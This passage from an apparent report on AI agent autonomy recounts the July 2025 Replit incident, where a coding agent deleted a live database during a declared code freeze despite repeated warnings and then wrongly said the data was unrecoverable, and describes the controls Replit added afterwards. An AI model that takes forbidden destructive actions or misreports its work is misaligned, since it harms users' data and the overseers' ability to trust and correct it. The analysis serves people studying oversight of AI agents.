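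The paper concludes that relaxing the limit did not make the code less safe. But it doesn't report separate incident rates for before and after, and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. A more convincing test would randomly assign code changes of similar risk to RADAR or to a human reviewer. The published figures do show that Meta, which has extensive automated tests and can undo most changes quickly, was able to extend automatic approval without an obvious rise in incidents.

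### How Replit withdrew access

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company has reduced its AI's autonomy. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes how Amazon brought back human and procedural checks in its retail business. But according to Fortune (2026), Amazon said only one of the incidents it had discussed was related to AI and none involved AI-written code. It also denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. The reset is therefore poor evidence that Amazon withdrew autonomy from an agent.

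Replit, which sells a coding agent that builds apps from requests in ordinary language, is a clearer case. In July 2025, the agent deleted an app's live database during a test by Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executives' records and 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it.

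SaaStr had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes, but nothing in the software enforced those instructions. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes.

| What failed | What Replit changed |
|---|---|
| The app had one database for both development and live use | Separate databases, with the agent restricted to the development one |
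| Users could not discuss plans without risking changes to the code | A planning-only mode |
| The agent gave wrong information about recovery | Access to Replit's documentation, and easier restoration |

Replit withdrew the agent's access to live data but let it keep working on the development copy, where mistakes did less damage, without making users approve every action. Earlier sessions without a deletion, however many, would not have justified keeping that access, because the agent could do most of its work without it.

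SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that a planning mode doesn't truly enforce a freeze, a problem it saw in all such tools.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. However, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database can still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the column's data. The live data is much safer than it was in July 2025, but its protection again depends partly on a person reading a prompt.
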